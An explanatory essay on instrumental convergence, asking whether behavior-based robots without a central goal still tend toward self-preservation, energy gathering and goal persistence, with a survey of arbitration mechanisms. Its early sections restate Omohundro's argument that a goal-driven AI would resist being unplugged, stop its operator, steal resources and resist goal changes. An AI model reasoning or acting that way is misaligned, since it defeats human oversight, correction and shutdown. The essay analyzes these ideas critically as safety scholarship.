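# Instrumental convergence and robots without a central goal: the evidence from behavior-based robotics

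## What is instrumental convergence, and what are robots without a central goal?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. A machine that plays chess and a machine that proves theorems have different goals, but both need to keep running, both need energy and hardware, and both will do worse at their original goals if someone gives them new ones. The claim comes from work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It supports the worry that a machine with a harmless goal might still resist shutdown or compete with people for resources.

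Behavior-based robotics is a way of building robots that began in the mid-1980s as a reaction to robots that planned everything before they moved. A behavior is a control module that links sensor readings directly to motor commands. For example, one behavior might turn the robot away from anything close, while another keeps the wall on its left. The robot runs many of these modules at once, and an arbitration rule determines which module, or mixture of modules, controls the motors at each moment. No part of the robot checks every action against one overall goal.

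Together, the two subjects raise the question of whether a machine tends to protect itself, gather resources and hold on to its purposes only if it has a central goal, or whether it does so regardless of its architecture.

### The claim about "any design"

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have a number of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the paper that March, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He argued that the same pressures would apply whatever the goal was, and whether the builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

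His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It picks actions by their predicted effect on the number of games it wins. It can't win any more games once someone unplugs it, so an action that makes unplugging less likely scores better than one that does not. The robot takes that action without fear and without valuing survival for its own sake. In a later and fuller version, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) called preventing unplugging an "instrumental subgoal". If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes another such subgoal.

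The same argument applies to resources. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. A goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to honesty, so the robot might consider theft and computer break-ins. The robot would also resist changes to its goal. If someone offered to make it value checkers too, it would judge the offer by its current goal and count a future self that spent half its time on checkers as a loss. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, which he thought odd or rare. A system very short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use, and a system facing an enemy might add a desire for retribution to its goals and reveal it as a deterrent.

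All of these arguments depend on some part of the machine predicting the results of an action and scoring them against a goal. As written, they don't apply to a machine that lacks either the prediction or the goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the wording that many later writers have adopted. He called certain instrumental values convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His arguments for individual values carry conditions that matter for robots. Survival is useful as a means when an agent's goal extends some way into the future, because the agent can then keep working toward it. An intelligent agent has reason to guard its final goals, but it will drop and replace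 subgoals all the time as it learns. Resources can serve almost any end, but gathering more may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire them easily or to turn them into anything useful.

Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that people in modern societies have no drive to file tax returns, though filing is a convergent means for them. They file because they can work out what happens if they don't. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He expected the thesis to hold more strongly for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice the reasons that apply to them.

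Bostrom's formulation contains an inference, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, took it apart. What he calls Goal Realization is the claim that some means would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. One does not guarantee the other. Money would help with many of his own goals, Thorstad observed, and he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. (His real target is a stronger claim again, about agents that pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and no laboratory robot can test that.)

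Thorstad also mentioned, but set aside, the difficulty that many arguments from usefulness to pursuit assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimizing them, which may not be obvious. This is the main difficulty for behavior-based robots. Goal Realization is close to trivial for them, since a charged battery helps a robot to sweep floors, carry cans or map a corridor. The open question is whether such usefulness leads to pursuit when the robot has no overall goal for the battery to serve. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares found the early arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", which is one reason to look at machines that people have built and run.

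### Why some roboticists gave up on planning first

Three well-known early mobile robots were Shakey, at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, the Cart at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. According to Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), each sensed its surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them. A planner then used only the model to produce a path toward whatever goal the operators had set, and finally the robot moved. Brooks called this sequence the sense-model-plan-act framework. The goal of such a robot is easy to locate because it is the planner's input, and the planned movements are meant to achieve it.

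The results from early robots such as Shakey and the Cart disappointed Brooks. Their computers were offboard, so their builders could choose the most powerful machines available, and the robots worked in specially prepared rooms where very little moved. Even so, they "operated excruciatingly slowly". Most of the computing time went into perception and model-building, and relatively little into planning and acting. The robots also handled change badly. As the sun moved during a long run, so did the shadows, and the Cart lost track of its position. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly shift a block, usually once in a run of many hours. The robot would not perceive the move, though it might later notice that the world was different. The researchers had assumed that they could solve the static case and then go on to the dynamic one, but according to Brooks, nobody ever extended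 these early systems that way.

Brooks had worked in the tradition he attacked. In *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his approach, Jordanous (2020) notes that Brooks was publishing on planning, model-based representation and symbolic reasoning in the early 1980s. She quotes a 1997 interview in which he recalled changing his mind because an insect can fly and navigate with about a hundred thousand neurons, and he did not believe that it was doing complicated symbolic mathematics. From late 1984 he built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) using a different approach.

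Brooks credited Philip Agre and David Chapman with the observation that most of what people do in a day is routine activity, not problem-solving. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling pointed out that a designer can use a formal account of a machine's beliefs and goals to design it, then compile that account away, leaving only simple circuitry. An observer can still legitimately describe the machine's goals, even though the running machine contains no symbols for them.

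Behavior-based robots rely on sensing the world directly instead of consulting an internal model. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) says that "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and leaves out no detail, and the robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. Each module connects sensing to action and produces some behavior by itself, so the engineer improves the robot by adding modules to a machine that already works. Brooks believed that this method could in time account for human intelligence as well. The robots of 1990 give little support to that belief, but they do support the narrower claim that a machine can act quickly and sensibly among moving people without a central model or a planner.

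### What "no central goal" means

A robot called Herbert is an example. Its job was to wander around offices at MIT, find empty soda cans, pick them up and bring them back to where it had started. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, allowed it no memory longer than three seconds and no internal messages between the modules that produced its behavior. It navigated by rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and the gap between its fingers determined which set of rules applied. It followed the outbound set when its hand was empty and another set when it held a can. Connell designed the second set so that the robot would retrace its route fairly reliably. If a person put a can in its hand, the hand closed and the arm retracted, as if Herbert had found the can itself.

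No part of Herbert contained anything equivalent to "collect cans and take them home", though anyone watching would have said it was trying to do that. Brooks remarked that it seemed to plan paths and build maps, though it did neither, and he called its behavior "apparently goal directed".

The phrase "no explicit global goal" therefore describes only what a controller contains. The controller of such a robot has no target or utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is) against which the robot compares all its actions. An observer might be able to describe the robot as if it were maximizing something, but that description would play no part in moving the motors.

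Such a robot still has a purpose, because its designer has a goal and arranges the modules so that together they achieve it. Herbert was built to collect cans. Brooks's method requires the mechanism that selects behaviors to meet "the long term goals that the robot designer has", so that a floor-cleaning robot does clean the floor in normal circumstances.

A robot without a central goal can still have local goals. Allen, the first robot in the series, had a layer that selected a distant place and headed for it while a lower layer dodged obstacles. Toto, which Maja Matarić programmed, built a map out of active modules, one for each landmark, and a person could send it to a landmark by pressing a button. If several destinations were active at once, Toto headed for the nearest. Brooks wrote that he rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine", and a page later that "such systems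 can have goals". Toto suggests how to reconcile these statements. Its destination is a pattern of activity in one part of the network, which influences where the robot heads. The robot doesn't judge everything else it does by that destination, and its collision-avoiding modules run whether or not it has one.

Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argued that Brooks's systems differ from traditional AI in rejecting central control, and that they have as much or as little representation as traditional AI does. Discussion of Brooks has often centered on his hostility to internal representations, partly because he put the word "representation" in a title, but Müller thought this was the wrong focus. His reading is more useful for questions about instrumental convergence, because a robot could carry a detailed map of a building and still have no overall goal, as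 Toto comes close to doing.

### How to recognize the tendencies in a robot

Omohundro and Bostrom framed their arguments in terms of an agent's reasons, which nobody can observe directly in a robot. To look for the convergent tendencies in a machine like Herbert, we have to define them by its behavior.

A robot shows self-preservation when it responds to a threat of damage, power loss or shutdown by acting to avoid it. The action should begin as the battery runs down or an obstacle gets close, and it should interrupt whatever the robot was doing. If a robot keeps running only because nobody has tried to turn it off, that isn't evidence for or against self-preservation.

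Resource acquisition means taking in or securing something the robot can use later, such as energy, material, space or information. A visit to a charger fits this definition and the previous one equally well, so it is weak evidence for acquisition in particular. In the arguments about chess robots and superintelligent machines, the machines accumulate resources, so a robot that gathers more than its present activity requires would be stronger evidence.

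Goal persistence has a weak and a strong form, and people can easily mistake evidence of the weak form for evidence of the strong one. In the weak form, a robot returns to the same goal after an interruption. For example, it sets off again for the same landmark after someone carries it across the room. Many simple devices do this too, such as a thermostat that returns a room to the same temperature each time someone opens the window. In the strong form, which Bostrom called goal-content integrity, an agent acts to prevent changes to its goals. A robot would show this by obstructing an operator who was about to reprogram it.

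### Three ways to arrive at a charger

Behavior alone does not settle what a tendency is evidence of, because robots can come to behave the same way in very different ways. Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, began his essay *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* with his vacuum cleaner. He was fairly sure that it had no fear of dying, though something in it kept it going, and he saw "a simple pragmatic return to its recharging station". That return is self-preservation by the definition above.

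A programmer may have written a rule that sends the robot to its charger when the battery voltage falls below a threshold. This kind of built-in drive is ordinary engineering. Brooks listed recharging among the things a good behavior-based robot should do, adding that it should recharge when its batteries are low and not when they are full. The programmer worked out that a robot with a flat battery can't clean floors before the robot was switched on.

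A robot might also come to recharge itself without anyone writing a rule about charging. An engineer might use artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many random controllers, scores each one with a fitness function, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. Suppose the score is the area of floor cleaned and doesn't include battery charge. Controllers that happen to steer toward the charger run for longer, clean more floor and are copied more often. After enough generations, the robots go to the charger. This is a selected tendency, which arose without the engineer specifying it or any robot reasoning its way to it.

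The remaining possibility is that charging is a derived subgoal. The robot has the goal of a clean floor and a model for predicting the results of its actions. It calculates that the battery will last ten minutes and cleaning the floor will take thirty, predicts that the floor will stay dirty if it carries on without charging, and goes to the charger first. Omohundro's chess robot reasons the same way about being unplugged.

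The three robots might look identical on video, but they can behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the battery is below the programmer's threshold but has eight minutes left, and the floor needs only five. The robot with the built-in rule stops cleaning and goes to charge. The evolved robot probably does too, unless its ancestors often faced this situation and benefited from finishing the floor first. The robot that plans finishes the floor. An engineer can tell a selected tendency from a built-in one by rerunning the evolution with a battery that never runs down. The habit of visiting the charger should then fail to evolve, whereas a programmer's rule would remain in the program.

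Only selected tendencies and derived subgoals bear on whether instrumental convergence is true of these machines, since the claim is about tendencies that arise because they are useful, without anyone asking for them. Designers who add charging routines to robots with quite different jobs do provide some evidence for Goal Realization, because they evidently find that charging serves all those jobs. But a built-in drive is there only because an engineer foresaw the need for it. If the programmer had forgotten the charging rule, the vacuum cleaner would have stopped in the middle of the carpet. Omohundro's drives, by contrast, are supposed to be there unless somebody takes steps to remove them.

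It seems reasonable to include selected tendencies here, although a strict reader of Bostrom might exclude them as well, because his agents act on reasons they recognize and an evolved controller recognizes nothing. When selection on a score that doesn't include charging produces a robot that seeks its charger, the robot is pursuing something useful, and Thorstad's point was that pursuit is much harder to demonstrate than usefulness. Omohundro counted genetic algorithms among the methods his argument covered, and he thought natural selection pushed animals toward rational behavior much as competition pushes economic agents. A derived subgoal is still the purer case, because the system works it out itself.

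### Why these robots are a test case

If the drives appear in systems "of any design", then they should appear in a system made of a few dozen behaviors and an arbitration rule. This is a fair reading of the phrase. At the 2008 conference, Omohundro said the argument applied to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed there. He began by taking up a remark from a talk by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had built robots with a reactive, behavior-based layer under a symbolic reasoner.

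The claim has important conditions, however. The system must be "sufficiently advanced", and part of the argument also requires that it have some ability to model the future effects of its actions. The definition of an intelligent system already includes a goal, so a critic could say that "any design" only means "any design that pursues a goal". Omohundro also expected advanced systems to converge on one particular architecture through learning and self-improvement, so "any design" would refer to a system's initial design rather than its design by the time the drives appear.

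Under these conditions, a positive result from robots would be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a reactive robot of 1990 never protected itself except where a programmer had told it to, a defender of the thesis could fairly answer that the robot was too simple. Herbert, with its three seconds of memory, could not represent a future in which someone had switched it off. A negative result shows that acting in the world does not by itself produce these tendencies, but it provides little evidence about more capable machines. If a robot with no planner and no central goal came to protect itself, and nobody had programmed it to, then the usefulness of staying in operation would have shaped its behavior without the chess robot's reasoning. Leaving out the central goal would then be a much weaker safeguard than it looks.

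## How do these robots decide what to do next?

Roboticists call the problem of deciding what to do next action selection, and an arbitration mechanism is one solution to it. How the mechanism works matters for instrumental convergence because a robot can treat its charger as a means to an end only if something in the mechanism connects the charger to that end. Some mechanisms contain such a connection, while others cannot contain one.

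### Subsumption: layers that override other layers

Brooks set out the first well-known mechanism of this kind, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He began with eight ordered "levels of competence". A robot at level 0 avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders around, and at level 2 it picks out distant places that look reachable and heads for them. Level 3 adds maps and route planning, and level 4 adds noticing changes in the surroundings. The top three levels add reasoning about identifiable objects, carrying out plans that change the world, and revising those plans based on how objects behave.

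In 1986, Brooks had reserved the upper levels of his design for planning, but his robot had reached only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. The earliest robot lacked a planner partly because the work had not got that far.

The engineer builds and debugs level 0 first and then never alters it. The next layer can read data from the layer below and override some of its signals, but the lower layer keeps running. Each layer consists of small modules, and each module is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules send one another messages along fixed connections, which Brooks called wires. The modules share no memory and run asynchronously, and nothing confirms that a message has arrived. If a new message reaches an input before the module has read the last one, the old message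 is lost, which Brooks said happened quite often.

A higher layer can override a lower one through inhibition, which blocks a module's output for a short time, or suppression, which replaces a module's usual input with another message. In the 1986 version, the designer chose a duration for each override. By 1990 Brooks preferred overrides that lasted only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the layer below took over again almost at once.

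The robot in the 1986 paper was Allen, which had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. At level 0, one module treated each point the sonars detected as exerting a repulsive force that weakened with the square of its distance, and added the forces together. If the total was large enough, a module called Runaway moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. Another module stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. Two people could herd Allen through a doorway by walking toward it.

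At level 1, a module called Wander produced a new heading about every ten seconds. Another module, Avoid, combined this heading with the repulsive force and sent the result toward the motors, suppressing Runaway's command.

Level 2 introduced a goal. When Allen had been idle for a few seconds, one module started a search for a corridor of free space, and another, Pathplan, received the result as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Pathplan sent headings to Avoid in place of the random ones and checked the robot's progress using its wheel measurements. Allen detoured around people who stepped in front of it but still reached the chosen place.

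Allen did store a goal, as two numbers in one module, but it lost goals easily. A sonar error sometimes placed the goal behind a wall, and Allen would drive toward the wall until the wall's repulsion roughly balanced the pull of the goal. The Avoid module ignored small forces, so the robot stopped. After a few seconds the idle robot began a new search, which reset Pathplan and erased the old goal. No part of Allen compared the old goal with the new one or treated the change as a loss.

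The wiring determines how the layers are ranked. All the layers can work on their own goals at the same time, and Brooks saw this as an advantage because the robot doesn't have to commit early to one goal. One of his examples of conflicting goals is a robot trying to reach a place quickly "while conserving power reserves". He listed saving power as a separate goal, whereas in Omohundro's argument it would be a means of reaching the place. A subsumption robot cannot record that relationship unless someone builds a module for it.

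Wiring priorities by hand gets harder as the number of behaviors grows. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (1990), Brooks listed combining more than about a dozen behaviors productively among the problems the field still had to solve. He called this the "macro" level of the subject, as opposed to the "micro" level of getting a single behavior, such as wall following, to work.

### Maes's network: goals that supply activation

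Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to do without hand-wired priorities. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes a mechanism in which modules raise and lower one another's activation until one is active enough to act. Maes was dissatisfied with both existing approaches because planners were slow and driven entirely by goals, while reactive systems did not represent goals and could not predict the results of their actions.

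Each of Maes's "competence modules" has three lists: the conditions that must hold before the module can run, the facts it should make true, and the facts it should make false. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) uses the running example of a robot that sands a board and spray-paints itself. Its module for picking up the board requires a board within reach and an empty hand. Running the module should make it true that the board is in the hand and false that the hand is empty.

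The robot also has an explicit list of goals, each with a strength that can vary over time. Sanding the board might have a strength of 40 and painting itself 90. Once the robot has sanded the board, that goal becomes a "protected goal", and the network makes modules that would undo it less likely to run.

Every module has an activation level, which the program updates at each time step:

1. Sensor readings add activation to modules whose conditions they match.
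2. Goals add activation to modules that could achieve them, in proportion to the goals' strengths. Protected goals subtract activation from modules that would undo them.
3. A module that is ready to run passes activation forward to the modules it would help to make ready. A module that is not ready passes activation backward to those that could supply its missing conditions. Every module also subtracts activation from any module that would undo a condition it needs.
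4. A decay function keeps the overall level of activation within bounds.
5. The program runs the module with the highest activation, as long as its conditions hold and its activation is above a threshold. That module's activation then goes back to zero.

In simplified form, the update for one module is:

new activation = decay [ old activation + φ(S + F) + γ(G + B) − δ(P + C) ]

S is the contribution from sensor readings, and F is the activation that other modules pass forward. G comes from the goals, and B from modules passing activation backward. P and C are the amounts that protected goals and conflicting modules take away. φ, γ and δ are settings for the whole network. Raising φ makes the robot respond more to its surroundings, raising γ makes it more goal-driven, and raising δ makes it more sensitive to conflicts. If δ is larger than γ, avoiding conflicts between goals counts for more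 than achieving those goals. Raising the threshold, θ, gives activation longer to spread, so the robot acts more slowly but takes more of the consequences into account. Another setting, π, sets the average level to which activation decays, and therefore how strongly the robot favors what it was already doing.

Suppose the board is within reach and the robot's hand is empty. The goal of a sanded board adds activation to the sanding module, which can't run because the robot isn't holding the board. The sanding module passes activation back to the pick-up module, which is also gaining activation from the sight of the board. The robot picks up the board because that makes sanding possible, and then sands it, without ever storing a two-step plan. Without the sanding goal, the pick-up module would no longer receive activation from the sanding module.

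The same links could make charging a subgoal. Suppose a designer lists a charged battery among the conditions for sanding and adds a module that charges the battery. When the battery is low, the goal of sanding the board sends activation through the sanding module to the charging module. If the robot has ten goals that all need power, all ten send activation to the charging module. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, and it happens without the designer having to make charging a goal.

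This robot is still very different from Omohundro's chess robot. The designer, not the robot, supplied the fact that sanding needs power. Activation flows backward only once the battery counts as low, and the network cannot estimate whether a long job will use more charge than the robot has left. Even so, this robot is an exception to the argument that behavior-based robots are free of instrumental pressures because they have no goals. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) defines an autonomous agent as a system that tries to satisfy "a set of time-dependent goals or motivations".

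Maes reported that the network took the effects of a sequence of actions into account before starting it, but that finding good settings by hand was sometimes very difficult. In a 1991 paper, she added a second network of the same kind to monitor the first and adjust its settings. Tyrrell (1994) tested the original mechanism in a detailed simulation of the choices an animal faces in the wild. He found several deficiencies and traced some of them to central features of the design, which he argued could not cope well with the kind of choices animals make.

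### Motor schemas: adding arrows

Allen's lowest layer added up repulsive forces, and Ronald Arkin used addition to arbitrate between all of a robot's behaviors. *TLAB, task learning architecture using behaviors*, a Purdue University report, lists his vector field approach alongside subsumption among the established solutions to the arbitration problem. Each of Arkin's behaviors, which he called motor schemas, produces a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. The schema for reaching a target produces an arrow toward it, and the schema for avoiding obstacles produces arrows that point away from them and grow longer as the robot gets closer. The robot multiplies each arrow by a weight, adds the results and moves in the resulting direction.

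If the target is due north and pulls with a strength of 1, and an obstacle to the northwest pushes toward the southeast with a strength of 0.5, the sum points about 29 degrees east of north. The robot curves around the obstacle without either schema taking over. Luc Steels later built robots in which every behavior also added its own contribution to the motors.

The goal in this system is a location stored in one schema. A designer who wanted the robot to recharge could add another schema that produced an arrow toward the charger and lengthened it as the battery ran down. The robot would include this arrow in the sum just like the others, and nothing would mark it as a means of reaching the target.

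If one behavior's arrow points to the left of a post and another's points to the right, adding them sends the robot straight into the post. Opposing arrows can also cancel out, as happened to Allen at the wall.

### DAMN: behaviors that vote

Julio Rosenblatt, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided the problem with the post by having behaviors score actions. In his Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or DAMN, behaviors vote on each possible action and a central arbiter picks the one that best satisfies the system's prioritized goals, "without the need to average commands" (Rosenblatt 1997, *DAMN*). On the university's outdoor vehicles, the actions were steering angles from hard left to hard right. Each behavior gave every angle a vote between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplied each vote by the behavior's weight, added up the results for each angle and chose the angle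 with the highest total. With a post ahead, left and right can both score well while straight on scores badly, so the vehicle goes around one side.

A made-up example shows how a robot of this kind could come to recharge itself. A small indoor robot has a chair directly in front of it, a target beyond the chair and slightly to the left, and a charger to the right. It can go left, straight or right. Avoiding obstacles and going to the target each have a weight of 1. The weight for returning to the charger is 1 minus the fraction of charge remaining, so it is 0 with a full battery and 0.9 when 10% is left.

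| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes: avoid obstacle | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Votes: go to target | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Votes: return to charger | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Total with battery at 100% | **+1.1** | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Total with battery at 50% | **+0.85** | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Total with battery at 10% | +0.65 | 0.0 | **+0.8** |

With a full battery, the robot goes left around the chair. The target behavior gives its highest score to going straight, but the chair is in the way. At half charge, left still scores well above right. The two directions score equally at 20%, and below that the robot turns right and heads for the charger.

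The robot chooses its action using only nine votes and three weights. The calculation includes no estimate of how far away the target is or how much energy the trip would take, and no part of it represents the fact that a flat battery would stop the robot from getting there. Someone watching would probably still say that the robot had put off its errand because it needed to recharge first.

If we remove the target by setting its weight to zero, the robot still goes to the charger, and now does so as soon as the battery is below 100%. If charging were only a means of reaching the target, it would serve no purpose once the target was removed.

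With the target back and the chair gone, the obstacle behavior votes equally for all three directions, so it no longer affects the result. In the remaining votes, going straight scores 1.0 at every battery level, while turning right scores only 0.4 even when the battery is empty. The robot therefore drives past its charger toward a target it may never reach. An engineer who saw this would fix it by letting the charger's weight rise well above 1. That fix depends on the engineer's understanding that the robot needs power to keep going, so by the definitions used here, the robot's trips to the charger are a built-in drive.

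The weights can also be learned instead of set by an engineer. The Purdue system also combined its behaviors in a weighted sum, but it adjusted the weights by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the program changes its settings to earn a higher score. If the score depended only on reaching targets and learning still raised the charger's weight, charging would be a selected tendency, even though the sum at any given moment would look the same as if an engineer had set the weights.

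Another arrangement comes closer to a utility function. According to a Carnegie Mellon summary of *DAMN*, behaviors could also indicate the utility of possible states of the world instead of voting for actions. To compare states, an arbiter must predict which action leads to which state, and prediction is one of the two things Omohundro's argument requires. But the scores still come from separate behaviors, and if the designer leaves the battery out of all of them, the robot will ignore it.

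### Behavior trees: priority from left to right

Game developers invented behavior trees to control characters, and roboticists increasingly adopted them from about 2012. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) describes the software library BehaviorTree.CPP as the de facto standard for using them in robotics. Its main example is Nav2, the navigation software for the widely used Robot Operating System. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) reports that finite-state machines were still more popular than behavior trees in industry in 2024.

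The program repeatedly sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree down through its branches, from left to right. The branches end in conditions, which check something about the world, and actions, which do something. Each reports success or failure, and an action can also report that it is still running. Two kinds of node make most of the choices between branches. A Sequence runs its branches in order and moves to the next only if the previous one succeeded, while a Fallback moves to the next only if the previous one failed. Every tick starts again from the root, so a branch on the left can interrupt an action further to the right.

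In Iovino and colleagues' main example, a robot has to pick up a cube and deliver it. A planner builds the tree backward from the goal. It starts with the condition that the cube is at the delivery point and pairs this, under a Fallback, with the action of placing the cube there. That action requires the robot to be holding the cube and to be at the delivery point, so the planner adds each requirement as a condition with its own action, then does the same for what those actions require. The finished tree skips steps that are already done. If someone moves the cube after delivery, the goal condition fails on the next tick and the robot fetches the cube again.

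The order of the branches matters. If the tree checks whether the robot is at the delivery point before checking whether it has the cube, the robot drives to the delivery point without the cube and then sets off to get it. As soon as it moves, it is no longer at the delivery point, so it turns back. This repeats indefinitely unless someone has limited the number of ticks.

The researchers then made the robot recharge whenever its battery ran low. They put a new Sequence at the root, with a battery check and a recharging action on the left and the whole delivery task on the right. The task receives no ticks until the battery check or the recharging action succeeds. The change added four nodes and left the rest of the tree as it was. An equivalent state machine needed a new connection from every other state to the recharging state. The researchers also added an emergency shutdown as a high-priority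 branch. An engineer can change whether shutting down or recharging comes first by swapping the two branches.

A tree built backward from a goal contains that goal as a condition that the program checks repeatedly. The planner reasons about means and ends when it builds the tree, and the robot then runs the tree without repeating that reasoning. This complicates the distinction between built-in drives and derived subgoals. The recharging branch here was built in by the researchers. If they had instead given the planner the rule that driving requires a charged battery, it could have derived recharging as a subgoal, but it would have done so before the robot moved.

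### Arbitration graphs: from robot soccer to cars

Researchers first developed arbitration graphs, a descendant of subsumption, for robot soccer. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer, 2020) adapts them to driving. Each behavior, such as following a lane or parking, has a function that produces a command, an invocation condition that determines whether it can start, and a commitment condition that determines whether it can continue. Modules called arbitrators choose among the behaviors whose conditions hold, using a fixed priority, a fixed sequence, random choice or the lowest cost, depending on the type of arbitrator. One arbitrator can be an option inside another, so the system forms a hierarchy.

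The researchers ran the system on a simulated 5.7-kilometer route through Karlsruhe, Germany. At one point the car was in the left lane and had to turn right from the right lane. The system scored each option by taking the negative of its expected speed in kilometers per hour, then adding 10 for each lane change the route would still require afterward and 5 if the maneuver was itself a lane change. It chose the option with the lowest score. Staying in the lane scored −25.0 + 10 = −15.0 and changing lanes scored −33.4 + 5 = −28.4, so the car changed lanes. A built-in bias toward the current choice, known as hysteresis, kept it from switching back and forth when two scores were close.

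Shortly afterward, the car changed lanes twice in a row to reach an exit. Its designers had not programmed a double lane change, but their formula penalized every lane change still needed, so each change was worth making. The usefulness of changing lanes was therefore already in the formula. The same formula would not lead a comparable car to treat fuel as useful, because it does not include fuel.

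These cars have a destination. Their planned route is part of a shared model of the surroundings that every behavior can read. The model also holds a map and the predicted movements of other vehicles. Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledged that the software as a whole follows the older sense-plan-act pattern, and that only its decision-making is behavior-based. Even the decision-making doesn't use a single score for everything. The software compares lanes by score, but it puts emergency maneuvers before parking, and parking before ordinary driving, regardless of score.

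*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a later version of the system that checks each command before the car carries it out. The arbitrator ranks the available options and passes the best one's command to a verifier. If the command fails the check, the arbitrator tries the next option. In a simulated test, the researchers made the condition for changing lanes too permissive while another car was coming up fast in the next lane. Without the verifier, the car began to change lanes at 1.9 seconds and crashed at 5.3 seconds. With it, the system predicted where the other car could be in the worst case and rejected the lane change, so the car stayed in its lane. If every option fails, the car makes an emergency stop, which does not have to pass the check.

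Most recently, *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) added remote operation by a person to the graph as one more behavior, at the top of the priority list. In one simulated test, a car stopped for a smoking manhole cover that its sensors had classified as an obstacle. After the car had stood still for 25 seconds, the remote-operation behavior became available and took over because it ranked highest. The operator adjusted the limits on the car's path, approved the new plan and handed back control once the car was past the manhole. The commitment condition holds until the operator releases the car, so the other behaviors can't take back control. Those behaviors were written before the operator was added and needed no changes, and none of them calculates a penalty for losing control.

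### Comparing the mechanisms

Mechanisms that have both goals and prediction are the most likely to produce derived subgoals. A robot can persist in a goal only if it stores that goal in lasting internal state. Learning is one way a robot can acquire selected tendencies. The table describes each mechanism in its usual form, but a designer can add features to any of them.

| Mechanism | Explicit goals | Lasting internal state | Prediction | Learning |
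|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Local ones, such as the heading and distance in Allen's Pathplan module | A little, in registers and timers; Toto also kept a map | Almost none | None in Allen; Toto learned its map |
| Maes's network | Several, each with a strength, plus protected goals | Activation levels carry over between steps | Yes, from each module's list of expected effects | Optional; a second network can tune the settings |
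| Motor schemas | A target location in one schema | None required | None | None in the basic form |
| DAMN | Target locations in some behaviors | Varies; some behaviors keep maps | Short-range, such as where a steering angle leads | None in the basic form; the Purdue system learned similar weights |
| Behavior trees | Often, as a condition to make true | Little; each tick starts from the root | None while running, though a planner may use it to build the tree | Optional; programs can learn or evolve trees |
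| Arbitration graphs for driving | A route in the shared model, and costs in some arbitrators | Yes, including the model and the current maneuver | Yes, of traffic and of the car's own path | Optional, inside individual behaviors |

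## Did hand-built robots protect themselves and gather energy?

Several hand-built robots protected themselves and gathered energy, because people had designed them to. The most informative cases are those where the designer supplied only part of the behavior and the rest came from how the robot's parts interacted with its surroundings. One such robot repeatedly rammed the devices that competed with it for electricity, although its program contained no instruction to ram anything.

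### Grey Walter's tortoises

The oldest example predates behavior-based robotics by more than thirty years. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, at home with his wife Vivian. He called them tortoises and was showing them to the press by December 1949. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* also counts them as the first behavior-based robots.

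Each tortoise had a photoelectric cell, a touch contact under its shell, two motors, and two vacuum tubes that amplified the cell's signal. In the dark it rolled in loops while the cell scanned the room. The signal from a moderate light, amplified by both tubes, stopped the scanning and sent the tortoise toward the light at full speed. The signal from a bright light was strong enough to have an effect after passing through only one tube, and it made the tortoise veer away. The tortoise therefore approached lamps from a distance and avoided them close up.

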